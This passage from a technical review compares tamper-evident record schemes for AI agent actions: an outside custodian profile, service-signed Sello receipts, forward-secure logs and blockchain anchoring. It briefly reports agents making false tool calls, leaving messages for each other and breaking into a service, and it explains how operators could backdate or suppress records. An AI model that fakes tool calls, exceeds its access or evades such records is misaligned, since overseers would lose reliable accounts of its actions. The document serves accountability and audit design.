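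It would be better for the client to choose and pay the custodian. This fits Emirdag's definition of custody as holding records on behalf of a "principal", the person or organisation the agent acts for. The custodian would then have a reason to favour the client, but it could do less harm. It cannot forge the company's signature, so it could not invent a damaging record. It could lose a record that helped the company, but the company would have a receipt proving that the record had existed.

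The profile also has no rule for what happens to the records if the operator stops paying. Its retention periods, such as seven years, are only labels. US regulators have found contracts that let a provider delete a broker-dealer's records over unpaid fees, so a client should settle this in advance.

Emirdag acknowledges that the company and the custodian could collude to replace record 41 and everything after it, with the custodian issuing new receipts to match. Emirdag rightly calls this "the fundamental limitation of any two-party evidence system", but more parties can be added. If the client receives a copy of each receipt as the custodian issues it, the new chain will not match the client's copies. The company could also register every record with a second custodian, or have outside witnesses cosign the log. The profile requires none of these measures. The custodian returns the receipt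 to whoever submitted the record, normally the company, which is the party the client is worried about.

### What the operator still controls

The company signs every record, and it should, because its signature prevents it from later disowning what it submitted. The profile requires the company to keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that uses a key without revealing it. Emirdag presents this as a defence in case someone takes over the recording software. The module stops a thief from copying the key, but it will normally sign whatever the software sends, including a false record.

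The company also decides what is material. Emirdag lists five types of action:

- transferring money or financial instruments
- making or changing a contract
- accessing regulated data
- making a decision that significantly affects someone
- changing an external system in a way that is hard to undo

The payment clearly counts. Deleting the "orders" database counts if the client or another firm hosts it, but if the database is on the company's own servers, the company could argue that it is not an external system. The list would not have covered most of the messages that OpenAI's agents left for each other, although METR relied on them heavily. Emirdag recommends treating any action with visible outside consequences as material, but does not require it.

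The profile does let a record refer to a signed statement of what the client wanted, which is the fact in dispute in the deletion case. If the client's engineer had approved the deletion with a key that the company did not hold, that reference would be excellent evidence. But the reference is optional, and at the profile's lowest level of identity checking, a record can leave out any proof that the agent had permission to act.

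The company also supplies the capture time, from which the 300-second limit runs. At 9.50 it could edit the record of the deletion, enter 9.49 as the capture time and submit the record at once. The profile sets no limit on the delay between an action and its capture, so the custodian would accept the record even if it gave the true time of the deletion, 09:14:31.

The admission time on the receipt is the only time in the process that the company does not supply. An auditor should compare it with the stated time of the action and ask about any long delay. The company could hide a delay by falsifying the action time, but the false time might conflict with the records of the client's bank or database host.

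A bank could close some of these gaps by refusing to make a payment until it saw a receipt. The profile lets the company record the start of a payment while the outcome is still pending, so a receipt can exist before the money moves. The bank would know that the custodian had logged the payment, but not that everything in the record was true. The profile does not require anyone to wait for a receipt.

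### Which missing records the numbers reveal

Emirdag wants outsiders to be able to detect omissions. In the companion specification, an unbroken sequence of record numbers means "no omissions", but it shows only that no numbered record is missing.

| What happens | What the sequence shows |
|---|---|
| The company gives the auditor records 40 and 42 but not 41 | A gap |
| The company submits record 42 without submitting 41 | The custodian rejects record 42 |
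| The custodian loses record 41 after admitting it | A gap, and record 42 has no record to link to |
| The company shows the auditor a chain that ends at 41 and hides 42 and 43 | No gap, but the custodian has records with higher numbers |
| The recording software never captures a payment | Nothing, because the next action takes the number |
| The company decides that an action is not material | Nothing |
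| The company makes the payment through a second agent that it never registered | Nothing, because each agent has its own chain |

In the fourth case, the outside custodian provides a real benefit over a log the company keeps itself. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) also relies on registration to protect against someone cutting off the end of a chain.

Emirdag argues that a gap in the record numbers can reveal suppression even if an attacker controls the recording software. That works if the attacker deletes a record after numbering it, but an attacker who drops the event before it gets a number leaves a chain that looks complete. Zhao's proof applies here too, because the custodian would receive the same records whether or not the missing action took place.

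An auditor can check for missing payment records if each record includes an outside reference, such as the bank's payment number, that can be matched against the bank statement. If the statement shows 44 payments in June and the chain has 43, one is missing. The custodian makes this comparison more useful because the company cannot quietly add the missing payment to the June records in September. The new record would go at the end of the chain, with a September admission time.

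### Rival drafts

Several other drafts propose formats for agent records, but in three of them a record can be valid even if no one outside the operator is involved.

*COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) uses "witness" to mean a digest of all the files from an agent's run, not an outside party. The operator can compute this digest alone, and can edit the files and compute a new one. G recommends registering the digest with a SCITT service, which would make later edits detectable, but a record is valid without registration.

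_The evidence.* Family_ (Msebenzi, 2026) describes a scheme in which the operator signs a record and publishes the public key. Any outsider can then use the record and the key to check whether the record is valid. Msebenzi acknowledges that the signature is not neutral third-party evidence and that an operator that controls every copy can produce two conflicting histories. The operator may place digests in a public log to prevent this, but the validity check does not depend on the log.

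Sharif's audit trail format recommends, but does not require, an outside copy for anything above a basic level of trust.

Emirdag's profile is the only one of the four that requires an outsider to take part, which is its main advantage. But this advantage is lost if the person checking a record follows the four-step procedure without looking at the receipt.

### Standing and adoption

All four documents are individual Internet-Drafts, so none is a standard. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it, and the IETF's usual notice says to cite drafts only as work in progress. Emirdag's profile is not a standard even though it requires compliance with SCITT, which is one.

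Emirdag works for VERIDIC, a company whose business is keeping such records. Anyone can use the companion specification for free, but VERIDIC's own system for storing records and managing keys and access is proprietary. VERIDIC also controls changes to the specification until a neutral committee takes over. The IETF status page lists one intellectual-property disclosure against the profile, which usually means someone holds or is seeking a relevant patent.

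None of this refutes the argument for an outside custodian, which the earlier cases support. But VERIDIC would benefit if every operator were required to have a custodian and if the rules on the custodian's own conflicts of interest stayed loose. Someone without a stake in the business should write those rules.

There is little public sign of adoption. Emirdag's profile names no customer or working custodian. According to the profile, most demand will probably come from companies that use AI for credit scoring and insurance pricing. The EU AI Act treats these uses as high-risk but does not require the companies to use an outside custodian.

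There is more evidence for a rival format, the Agent Action Capsule. The July slides from IETF describe a test in which developers registered one signed statement with two services, one running Microsoft's software and the other the project's own live log. Both receipts passed verification. This is good evidence that SCITT receipts work across different software, but it does not show that any business relies on them. The same tests also showed that the drafts all turn a record into bytes and an identifier in slightly different ways, so an auditor who handles records from several operators may need a different procedure for each format.

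## Receipts signed by the services an agent calls: the Sello protocol

In Emirdag's profile, an outside custodian keeps the log, but the operator still writes and signs every record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol, Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's call, rather than the operator, signs a receipt for it. When an agent orders goods, for example, the shop signs the receipt with a key that the agent's operator never has.

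### Four places for the signing key

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines a standard for agent records called agent non-repudiation. The record must have an entry for every action of an agreed kind, showing which agent acted, the action's input and output, and its place in the sequence. Nobody, including the operator, should be able to alter or deny any of this afterwards without a verifier noticing. Whether a record can meet this standard depends largely on where the signing key is kept.

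The easiest place to keep the key is inside the agent's own process. In *Mediator Receipts*, Waldrep calls this self-attestation, because an attacker who hijacks the agent can also influence what it signs. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes an improvement in which the runtime, the program that carries out tool calls, holds the key instead of the language model. If the model claims to have searched a mailbox but never did, it cannot produce a receipt for the search. This catches a model's false claims about tool calls with little overhead, but as Figuera points out, it does not protect against the operator, who controls the runtime.

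A gateway is a separate program that the agent's traffic passes through. Waldrep develops one called Pipelock, which signs receipts with a key that the agent cannot reach. This works only if the operator installs Pipelock properly. If the agent and the gateway run under the same user account, Waldrep considers the receipts no better than self-attestation. Even when Pipelock is installed properly, the operator still runs it, and Waldrep has not yet built a version in which an outsider signs the receipts.

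Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, warns that a gateway receipt marked "allow" shows that the gateway permitted an action, but not that the action took place. Farley's draft lets a receipt include signed statements from other parties, such as a fund administrator. A verifier should treat such a statement as independent only after confirming, from a source outside the receipt, that the gateway's operator does not control the key that signed it. Checking that this key differs from the gateway's is not enough, since the operator can create as many keys as it likes.

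Emirdag's profile puts the key in a hardware security module. Adobe did the same, but in 2012 it found two malicious programs with valid Adobe signatures. According to SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware*, the private key had never left its module. The attackers had taken over a server that was allowed to request signatures and used it to get the programs signed. The Next Web (2012) reports that Adobe shut down the signing system within minutes of receiving one of the programs, and that people then checked every file before the replacement system signed it. An operator could get a false log entry signed more easily than Adobe's attackers got their programs signed, because it can send the request openly.

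The fourth place is the service the agent calls. AWS's CloudTrail already works roughly like this for requests to AWS, although the customer can switch it off.

| Where the key is | Who could forge a record | Who could suppress one |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The agent, an attacker who hijacks it, or the operator | The agent, an attacker who hijacks it, or the operator |
| The operator's gateway | The operator, or an intruder in the gateway | The operator, or an agent that finds a way round the gateway |
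| The operator's hardware module | Anyone who can send it signing requests, including the operator | Anyone who controls the software that sends the requests |
| The called service | The service, or a thief with its key | The service, a log that withholds entries, or an agent that acts without calling a service |

Only the last of the four arrangements prevents the operator from forging records. None of them guarantees an entry for every action, so none fully meets the standard of agent non-repudiation.

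Several parties can also share one key through threshold signing, in which each holds a share and a minimum number must cooperate to sign. If the company in the deletion case held one of three shares and a signature needed two, it could not sign alone. NIST (2026) has called for designs of this kind, but the other parties would still need their own way of checking what they sign.

### Keys that change after every entry

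An operator can also limit the damage from a stolen key by changing it constantly. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for a machine that an intruder might one day take over. A trusted machine elsewhere knows the log's first key. After each entry, the logging machine computes the next key from the current one and erases the current one:

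A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

Here A_j is the key for entry j. The machine uses it to compute a keyed digest, or tag, over the head of the hash chain at that point. In the deletion case, this would work as follows:

1. The company's recorder writes entry one and tags it with A_1. It hashes A_1 to get A_2, then erases A_1.
2. It does the same for entries two and three, after which only A_4 is left on the machine.
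3. An intruder breaks in and finds A_4.
4. To change entry two, the intruder needs new tags for entries two and three, which require A_2 and A_3. Getting them from A_4 would mean running the hash function backwards, which is impractical.
5. The trusted machine computes every key from A_1 and checks the tags.

Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry under a key derived from A_j, so the intruder cannot read the old entries either. The intruder can delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the deletion the next time it receives the log.

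This property, forward security, protects only what the recorder wrote before the break-in. The intruder can write anything from then on, and Schneier and Kelsey mention that a clever one might fake the record of an attack hours after the real one. If the machine has a reliable connection, it is better to send every entry to the trusted machine immediately. In *Interesting bit of a quote*, Travis H. (2006) reproduces a later warning from Kelsey that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

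The company can alter the log much more easily than the intruder can. If it copied A_1 before the recorder erased it, it can hash the copy once to get A_2 and again to get A_3. It then changes entry two, recomputes the chain and writes new tags. The trusted machine derives the same keys from A_1, so the altered log passes its check.

This problem would remain even if an outsider supplied the first key, because the logging machine must hold A_1 when it writes the first entry, and the company administers that machine. The scheme depends on erasure, and an outsider cannot confirm afterwards that it happened.

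The standard logging software on many Linux computers includes a version of this technique that changes the key at fixed intervals. The administrator keeps a separate verification key. When an engineer asked the developers whether an attacker with that key could alter old entries unnoticed, Poettering (2021) replied in *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization* that "all bets are off". An operator that sets up the sealing on its own machines normally has that key.

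The software itself also had flaws. In *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, Dörre and Ottenhues found that an intruder could forge entries from any time in the past without the validation tool detecting them. Another flaw let an intruder cut off part of the log. They demonstrated the attacks with working code and proposed patches for the more serious flaws.

Schneier and Kelsey describe an extension that would constrain a company with a copy of A_1. Machines regularly send each other the current heads of their chains, and each records what it receives in its own log. If one of those machines belonged to the client, the company's new chain would conflict with the heads in the client's log, no matter which old keys the company had kept.

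### One purchase through Sello

Suppose the software company also runs a purchasing agent for the client. On 3 March the agent orders 40 keyboards from an online shop that uses Sello. In Figuera's terms, the client is the agent's owner, the company is the operator and the shop is the service.

Before the agent starts work, the client creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The public key goes into the authorisation token, which the agent presents to show that it may act for the client. The token's issuer signs the whole token, so if the agent replaces the client's key, the signature check fails. Figuera found no earlier system that binds an encryption key to a token in this way.

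When the order arrives, the shop and the log take these steps:

1. The shop checks the issuer's signature on the token.
2. It accepts the order. It could also refuse, and the receipt would then show the result "denied".
3. It writes the body of the receipt, with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, the result, the time, and digests of the order and of the shop's reply.
4. It encrypts the body with the client's public key, taken from the token.
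5. It adds a readable header and signs the whole receipt. The header identifies the shop's key and contains the digest of the token and the address of a public log.
6. It submits the receipt to that log.
7. The log returns an inclusion proof.

Later, the client finds and checks the receipt:

1. It hashes its own copy of the token.
2. It asks each log it trusts for entries with that digest in the header.
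3. It confirms that the header gives the address of the log that returned the entry.
4. It checks the inclusion proof against a root that outside witnesses have cosigned.
5. It looks up the shop's public key in a registry.
6. It checks the shop's signature.
7. It decrypts the body with its private key.
8. It reads the result.

The company has no part in any of this after its agent sends the order.

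Suppose 400 keyboards arrive, although the company's log shows an order for 40. The receipt contains only a digest of the order, so the client has to get the exact order from the company and hash it. If the digests match, the shop signed for an order of 40 and will have trouble blaming the agent. If they don't, either the company has changed its copy or the shop signed a false digest, and the client cannot tell which from the receipt. Sello lets a service add its own fields to the encrypted body, and it would be sensible to require a quantity and a price.

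To use the receipt in court, the client must let an expert decrypt it or watch the decryption, because the shop's signature covers the encrypted version. If the client has lost its private key, nobody can read any of its past receipts.

### What the security claims depend on

Figuera makes four security claims. Nobody can alter a receipt unnoticed, and outsiders cannot read its body. An attacker who controls both the agent and its operator cannot forge one. Nobody can remove or change a receipt in the log without leaving evidence. The analysis is informal, but the claims follow from how signatures, encryption and witnessed logs work.

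They hold only if the attacker has neither the services' signing keys nor the owner's private key. Figuera also assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest.

The client must also trust the token's issuer and whoever runs the registry of services' keys. Figuera's list of assumptions leaves out the issuer, but if the company issues the token, it can replace the client's encryption key with its own. A dishonest registry operator could list the company's key as the shop's, which would let the company sign receipts in the shop's name. Figuera describes the registry as a placeholder and expects later versions to replace it.

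If a thief steals the shop's key, Sello limits the damage by checking when the log received each receipt. Suppose the theft happens on 5 March and the registry revokes the key from 9 March. If the thief signs a false receipt on 12 March and dates it 3 March, the client rejects it because the log received it after the revocation. A false receipt that reached the log on 7 March would still pass. Clients may also use a copy of the registry that is up to 24 hours old, so some could accept the stolen key for up to another day.

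The choice of algorithms is a more serious concern. Sello signs with Ed25519 and encrypts with X25519, which use closely related 256-bit curves. Figuera calls the security of Ed25519 well established, but the paper appeared six months before the warnings of December 2026. If Valsorda's suspicion about such curves is right, an attacker could forge new receipts and read every old one, because receipts cannot be removed from an append-only public log. A service would need post-quantum encryption before publishing anything that has to stay secret for years.

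Sello needs little computing power. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28 milliseconds, and an owner could check 100,000 receipts in roughly 32 seconds. Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, however large the order. A service that handles 1,000 calls a second would use nearly half of one processor core and add about 40 gigabytes of log entries a day.

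These tests used a simulated log on the same machine, so they do not show how long it takes to publish a receipt. Figuera recommends that services reply to the agent first and publish in the background. This avoids delays, but the purchase can then go through before any receipt exists. If the shop's software crashes at that moment, the client may never get a receipt.

### Actions that leave no receipt

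The client could also miss receipts that exist. If the log holds twenty matching receipts but returns only ten, those ten still pass every check. Sello's reference log, Rekor, does not index the token digest, so the client's search may need extra software, and that software could also overlook entries.

Figuera suggests several remedies. The log could sign a statement that its results are complete, or services could publish each receipt in more than one log. The surest method is for the client to download the whole log and search it, but few clients would want 40 gigabytes a day from a single busy service. A simpler addition would be for each service to number the receipts it issues under a token, so that a receipt missing from the middle would leave a gap.

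The company can also avoid creating a receipt under the client's token by having the agent order through the company's own account with the shop, if it has one. Any receipt will then have a different reference and encryption key. An agent that breaks into a service, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, has no reason to present its owner's token.

Many actions never reach an outside service. In the deletion case, Sello would be useful if another firm hosted the database, because that firm would sign a receipt for the deletion command. If the company hosted the database itself, it would be both operator and service, and would be signing receipts for its own agent. Neither receipt would show whether the client's engineer approved the deletion.

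Figuera calls this the most fundamental limitation, because the owner of an agent that makes no outside calls sees an empty log and cannot tell what the agent did. The paper sketches a partial remedy in which chosen services publish a short "heartbeat" receipt at regular intervals, even when the agent has not called them. A missing heartbeat would suggest that someone was blocking receipts. But heartbeats from a shop would not show that the agent had deleted a file on the company's own machine.

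Recording local actions requires a recorder on the machine where the agent runs. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes one for people who run agents on their own computers. The agent must act through a trusted program, which checks its permissions and enters each action in a Merkle tree. In Zhang's tests, this typically took less than 1.3 milliseconds per action. The design protects the record from the agent, but Zhang states that it does not protect against anyone with full administrative access to the machine. That is reasonable when the owner is the administrator and wants to monitor the agent. If the agent ran on the software company's servers, the company would have that access.

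### When the shop has its own interest

A shop is independent of the company that runs the agent, but it has a stake in its own sales. If the client refuses to pay for 400 keyboards, the shop benefits from a receipt showing that the agent ordered them. The shop could also invent an order, because it has seen the token and so has everything it needs to sign a receipt for a call that the agent never made. The client would find the false receipt in the log, and it would pass all the checks.

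Figuera's answer is to compare receipts from several services. A real purchase might also produce receipts from the payment company and the courier, so an order that neither recorded would look suspicious. Figuera presents this as an extra defence and acknowledges that it proves nothing by itself. It works best when the services have different interests, since a payment company gains little by helping a shop exaggerate one order. It does not help when an action involves only one service, or if the shop and the payment company agree on a false account.

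To avoid counting duplicates, Sello's client treats two receipts as one event if they have the same signer, token, action and digests and the same time to the nearest second. A dishonest shop can evade this rule by signing a second receipt dated a minute later. The rule can also count two real calls as one if an agent makes the same request twice within a second and gets the same reply.

Having both sides sign would be a better safeguard. If the company had to sign each order and the shop had to include that signature in its receipt, the shop could not invent an order without the company's key, and the company could not deny an order it had signed. Signet, an open-source project that Figuera compares with Sello, has a form of this, in which the server that receives a call adds its own signature to the response. Figuera's comparison table marks Signet as lacking a signature from the receiving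 side, which contradicts the paper's description of it. Signet does lack the public log, so no other system in the comparison has all of Sello's features, but the difference between the two is smaller than the table shows.

### What the public log reveals

The body of a receipt is secret, but its header is public. Anyone can see which service signed, when the log received the receipt and which other receipts share its token digest. An observer could learn that one agent called a bank thirty times last week and a clinic twice, even without knowing who the client is.

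The services can learn more because they have the token. The shop, for example, can compute the digest and find every other service that the agent called with the same token, including rival shops. Figuera requires tokens to contain at least 128 bits of randomness, which prevents strangers from guessing them but doesn't stop a service that has received one. The paper also suggests private information retrieval, which hides a reader's query from the log's operator. This would protect the client's searches, but it would not stop the shop from searching. Using a separate token for each service would prevent the shop from linking the receipts, but the client would have to keep track of more tokens.

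Figuera also proposes encrypting each receipt to a regulator as well as to the owner. An investigator could then read the receipts without the owner's cooperation, which would be useful if the owner were a suspect. However, anyone holding the regulator's key could read a great many people's transactions.

### Why a shop would take part

According to Figuera, no service had adopted Sello when the paper appeared, and none had any reason to. By mid-June 2026, Sello had a Python package that lets a service issue receipts. The package's example uses a mock calendar and a log on the developer's own computer.

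Figuera hopes regulation might create demand and points to the logging duties in the EU AI Act. Those duties seem unlikely to help, because they would not require a shop to sign anything when it merely receives an order from someone's agent. Figuera also suggests customers might pay more to deal with services that issue receipts, but concedes that this would take time.

Linking receipts to payment is more promising, because a seller already has to deal with the buyer when taking payment. x402, a protocol for paying for web services, has an extension that does part of what Sello does. According to x402's *Signed Offers & Receipts*, the seller's server signs an offer that states the price and where to send the money. After payment, it signs a receipt showing what the buyer requested, the payer's address and the time. The receipt doesn't include the amount, so a buyer who may need to prove the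 price would need to keep the offer too.

The receipt shows only that the seller's server reported success, although the documentation presents it as proof of delivery. It is still useful against an operator, which cannot forge the seller's signature. But the extension returns the receipt to whoever made the request and describes no public log. If the company's agent makes the purchase, the company's software receives the receipt, and the client sees it only if the company passes it on.

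## Anchoring agent logs to a public blockchain: the Agent Flight Recorder

Anchoring requires less of other organisations than Sello, which needs shops to sign receipts, or Emirdag's profile, which needs a custodian to store records. The operator keeps its own log and only has to publish digests of it. The Agent Flight Recorder, designed by Bindschaedler and colleagues, publishes its digests on a public blockchain, a ledger maintained by many independent computers. The idea of publishing digests dates back to the early 1990s, when they were printed in a newspaper.

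### Digests in the newspaper

An inventor can prove the date of an idea with a laboratory notebook, because its numbered, sewn-in pages make a late insertion easy to spot. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) looked for an equivalent for computer files, which can change without leaving a mark. A timestamping service that kept a dated copy of every document would need a lot of storage, could lose the copies and could read them all. Haber and Stornetta therefore had the customer send only a digest of the document, which the service signs together with the time. A dishonest service could still sign a false time.

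Their first remedy was to link the certificates. Each one contains data from the certificate before it, and the service tells each customer who came next. Suppose the software company in the deletion case submits its log as request 500. To put a different log in that place later, the service would have to fit it between requests 499 and 501, whose owners already hold their certificates. A sceptical court can check with those customers, then their neighbours, and so on. The service could still cheat by inventing a chain of false certificates longer than the court is willing to check. *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* describes a further attack, in which colluding parties can backdate documents.

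The second remedy uses the document's digest to pick a random set of customers, each of whom must sign the time. If half of all customers are corrupt and the digest picks 50, a forger would have to try about a quadrillion documents to find one whose digest picks only corrupt customers. The drawback is that many customers must be available to sign at short notice.

Publishing a digest is simpler. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, combined many customers' digests in a Merkle tree and suggested printing the root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies all over the country. Haber (1994), in *coming soon*, told a mailing list that by June 1994 the inventors had been printing a root every week in the Sunday *New York Times* for more than two years. Their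 company, Surety, continued the practice, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has photographs from 2018 of Haber with the current digest circled in the newspaper.

Haber and Stornetta also explained why a company's routine records benefit from timestamping. A firm that handles thousands of documents a day doesn't know which few will later prove incriminating. If it timestamps them all immediately, it commits itself to their wording before it knows what it would want to change. Haber and Stornetta called such documents "tamper-unpredictable". Most of an agent's log fits this description, but the deletion fits it less well because the company could see within minutes that entry two would cause trouble.

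### Timestamping authorities and OpenTimestamps

Most timestamping today doesn't use a newspaper. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, sets out the usual method. A customer sends a digest to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. The authority never sees the document, and the token doesn't name the customer.

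The verifier has to trust the authority's clock and key. If someone steals the key, even old tokens can no longer be trusted, because the thief can sign a new token with any date. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that customers get tokens from two authorities.

Weak cryptography is a similar threat, and the warnings of December 2026 make it practical. The remedy is to get a new token, made with a stronger method, before the old method fails. Bayer and colleagues point out that the new token must cover both the document and the old token. The 1991 paper proposed renewing the old token alone, which fails if someone learns to make two documents with the same digest.

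OpenTimestamps, which Todd announced in 2016, uses the Bitcoin blockchain instead of an authority:

1. The user's software computes a file's digest and sends it to a public server.
2. The server combines all the digests it receives in one second into a Merkle tree.
3. A second server, called a calendar, promises to get the root into Bitcoin and makes the proof available later.
4. Within a few hours, a Bitcoin transaction includes a digest that depends on the root.
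5. The user downloads the rest of the proof, after which neither server is needed.

One transaction can cover any number of files, so the service is free to use. The servers can go offline, but they cannot forge a timestamp, because the proof has to end in a real Bitcoin block.

The weakness of this method is that Bitcoin's timestamps are imprecise. Todd considers them very likely to be right to within two or three hours, and almost certain to be right to within a day. That is precise enough to show that a log existed months before a lawsuit, but not whether the company anchored its log before or after an edit at 9.50 on the morning of the deletion.

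### What the flight recorder writes down

The Agent Flight Recorder combines a log format designed for agents with its own publishing scheme. It intercepts each tool call and stores eight fields. In the deletion case, one event could replace all three entries in the company's log.

| Field | What it would contain for the deletion |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
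| Policy evaluation | Which guardrail checked the command, its verdict and the version of the policy |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and what the approver was shown; here, nobody |
| Execution | The exact command that ran |
| Effects | The database server's confirmation |
| Context provenance | Digests of what the agent had read, and whether it was working on test or live data |
| Code provenance | Digests of the agent's software and tools |
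| Delegation provenance | Which other agent, if any, asked for the deletion |

Recording intent separately from execution lets an investigator check whether the command that ran was the one the model proposed. The approval field matters most in this dispute. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that in real use it contain the approver's signature over the specific action. The company could not forge that signature if the client's engineer held the key.

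The recorder's designers left out the model's reasoning because it varies between models, it may reveal private or proprietary information, and the model's supplier may forbid customers to log it. These are real obstacles, but leaving out the reasoning also removes useful evidence. METR's investigators recognised false tool calls partly because OpenAI's agents discussed them in their reasoning, and this recorder would have kept the false calls without the discussion.

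The operator keeps the full contents of each event in its own store, encrypted. A smaller record, with the event's number, time, tool name and the digest of its contents, goes into the hash chain. Each event has its own decryption key, so the operator can open three of 1,000 events for an auditor and keep the rest closed. The recorder derives these keys from one key per batch, so a court that obtained the batch key could read the whole batch.

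### From events to a published value

The recorder groups events into batches, which the paper calls epochs, and builds a Merkle tree over each. It then links the batches:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

Here M_t is the Merkle root of batch t, and R_t is the value that goes on the blockchain. For the first batch, a string of zeros takes the place of the previous value.

Suppose the deletion falls in batch 7, whose Merkle root is 2ce8, and the value published for batch 6 was b3f1. The recorder joins 2ce8 and b3f1 and hashes the result to get 71d0. It sends 71d0 to a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. The contract stores 71d0 with the batch number, the time of the block, the address that sent it and a pointer to the previous value.

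An auditor who later receives the deletion event checks it as follows:

1. Decrypt the contents, hash them and compare the result with the digest in the record.
2. Hash the record and combine it with the digests in its inclusion proof (seven for a batch of 100) to get 2ce8.
3. Join 2ce8 and b3f1, hash them, and compare the result with the published 71d0.
4. Check that each published value points back to the one before.

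If the company has changed the approval, the calculation gives a different value, say 0fa9. If the company leaves out batch 7, b3f1 and the log it hands over don't produce the value published for batch 8.

### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code on one computer. Most of the tests used synthetic workloads, in which a program generated up to 10,000 tool calls. To check the overhead on real data, they replayed five recordings of the coding agent SWE-agent, with 38 events in all. They also sent 100 transactions to a test version of Base, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain.

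They added one layer at a time and tried four kinds of tampering.

| Layer added | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Reordering caught | Second history caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain log) | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight-field format | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Merkle batches | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
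| Published values | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than the plain log. The paper describes the totals as the added overhead. Either way, the overhead is trivial next to a tool call that reads a file or queries a database. At the 99th percentile, an event took about 30 milliseconds, because every hundredth event closes a batch and the recorder has to sign a transaction. That figure excludes the time the network takes to accept the transaction.

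The bare chain scored 90 per cent because the researchers tampered with the log at ten positions and it caught nine of the changes. It missed the change to the final entry because no later entry contains that entry's digest. A Merkle batch catches this change because the batch has already fixed the digest of every entry in it. In a log of 10,000 entries, a bare chain would still miss only a change to the final entry, but that entry may record what the agent did just before everything stopped.

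These edits were also clumsy, because the simulated attacker left the later digests unchanged, whereas an operator could recompute them. The test of a second history comes closest to an operator's attack. The researchers recorded one history and published its values, then used another recorder to make a different but internally valid history. Only the comparison with the published values exposed it, so all the protection against the operator comes from the last layer.

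The eight-field format also makes a log easier to search. In a staged attack, a text search for guardrail decisions returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured field returned only the relevant one. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, so the gap between the two methods will probably be smaller in real investigations.

### The price of a shorter gap

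Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas. Publishing one value took 91,800 units on average. With 100 events in a batch, 100,000 events need 1,000 transactions, and the paper assumes that a unit costs 30 billionths of an ether and that an ether costs $2,500:

- 1,000 × 91,800 = 91.8 million units of gas
- 91.8 million × 30 billionths = 2.754 ether
- 2.754 × $2,500 = $6,885

The paper assumes a price of 0.01 billionths of an ether per unit of gas on a layer-2 network such as Base, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. The same calculation then gives $2.30. The amount of gas was measured, but the 3,000-fold difference in cost comes entirely from the two assumed gas prices, which change all the time.

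Smaller batches cost more but reach the blockchain sooner, so the operator has less time to rewrite them. The paper's figures assume one event per second.

| Events per batch | Time to fill a batch | Cost of 100,000 events on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

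Real agents don't work at a steady pace. If the company's agent stopped after deleting the database, a batch of 100 might not fill for days, and the company could rewrite the record of the deletion until it did. A recorder should therefore also close a batch after a fixed interval. At the paper's prices, publishing every five minutes, or 288 times a day, costs nearly $2,000 a day on Ethereum but about 66 cents on the cheaper network, where there is little reason to accept a long gap between publications.

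Even then, the protection starts only once the network has accepted the digest. Brömme explains that the relevant time is when anyone can verify that the digest is in the ledger and, on some ledgers, when it has become final. Fees and network delays affect when digests arrive, so their order doesn't reliably show the order of events. If two agents publish separately, only sequence numbers and links between their logs can show which acted first.

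### Is a blockchain the only neutral option?

Bindschaedler and colleagues report that, of the five configurations they evaluated, only publishing on a blockchain let a neutral outsider verify the record without agreeing on an intermediary beforehand. But all five were layers of their own system. They also compared timestamping authorities, transparency logs and signed digests, but acknowledge that they did not run any of them.

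The deletion case is a counterexample, because a court can check the log without any intermediary, using only the signed head that the company sent to its client.

A blockchain is useful when the person who needs the evidence was not sent anything. A supplier or a rejected job applicant could look up the published values, even if the company had gone bankrupt. But newspapers and cosigned transparency logs can provide this too. All three require the verifier to trust something and to know something in advance.

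| Where the digest goes | What the verifier must trust | What the verifier must know |
|---|---|---|
| To the client, signed | That nobody had stolen the company's key | The company's public key |
| To a timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | The authority's public key |
| Into a newspaper | That the library's copies are genuine | Which notice to look for |
| Into a cosigned log | That too few witnesses collude to deceive it | The keys of the log and its witnesses |
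| Onto a public blockchain | That the network keeps running and preserves its history | Which contract and address the operator uses |

The last row matters because the paper's comparison lists no agreement as necessary for a blockchain, yet the paper states elsewhere that the operator must announce its contract and address through some other channel. The scheme therefore still depends on people agreeing on the address, although that is easier than agreeing on whom to trust.

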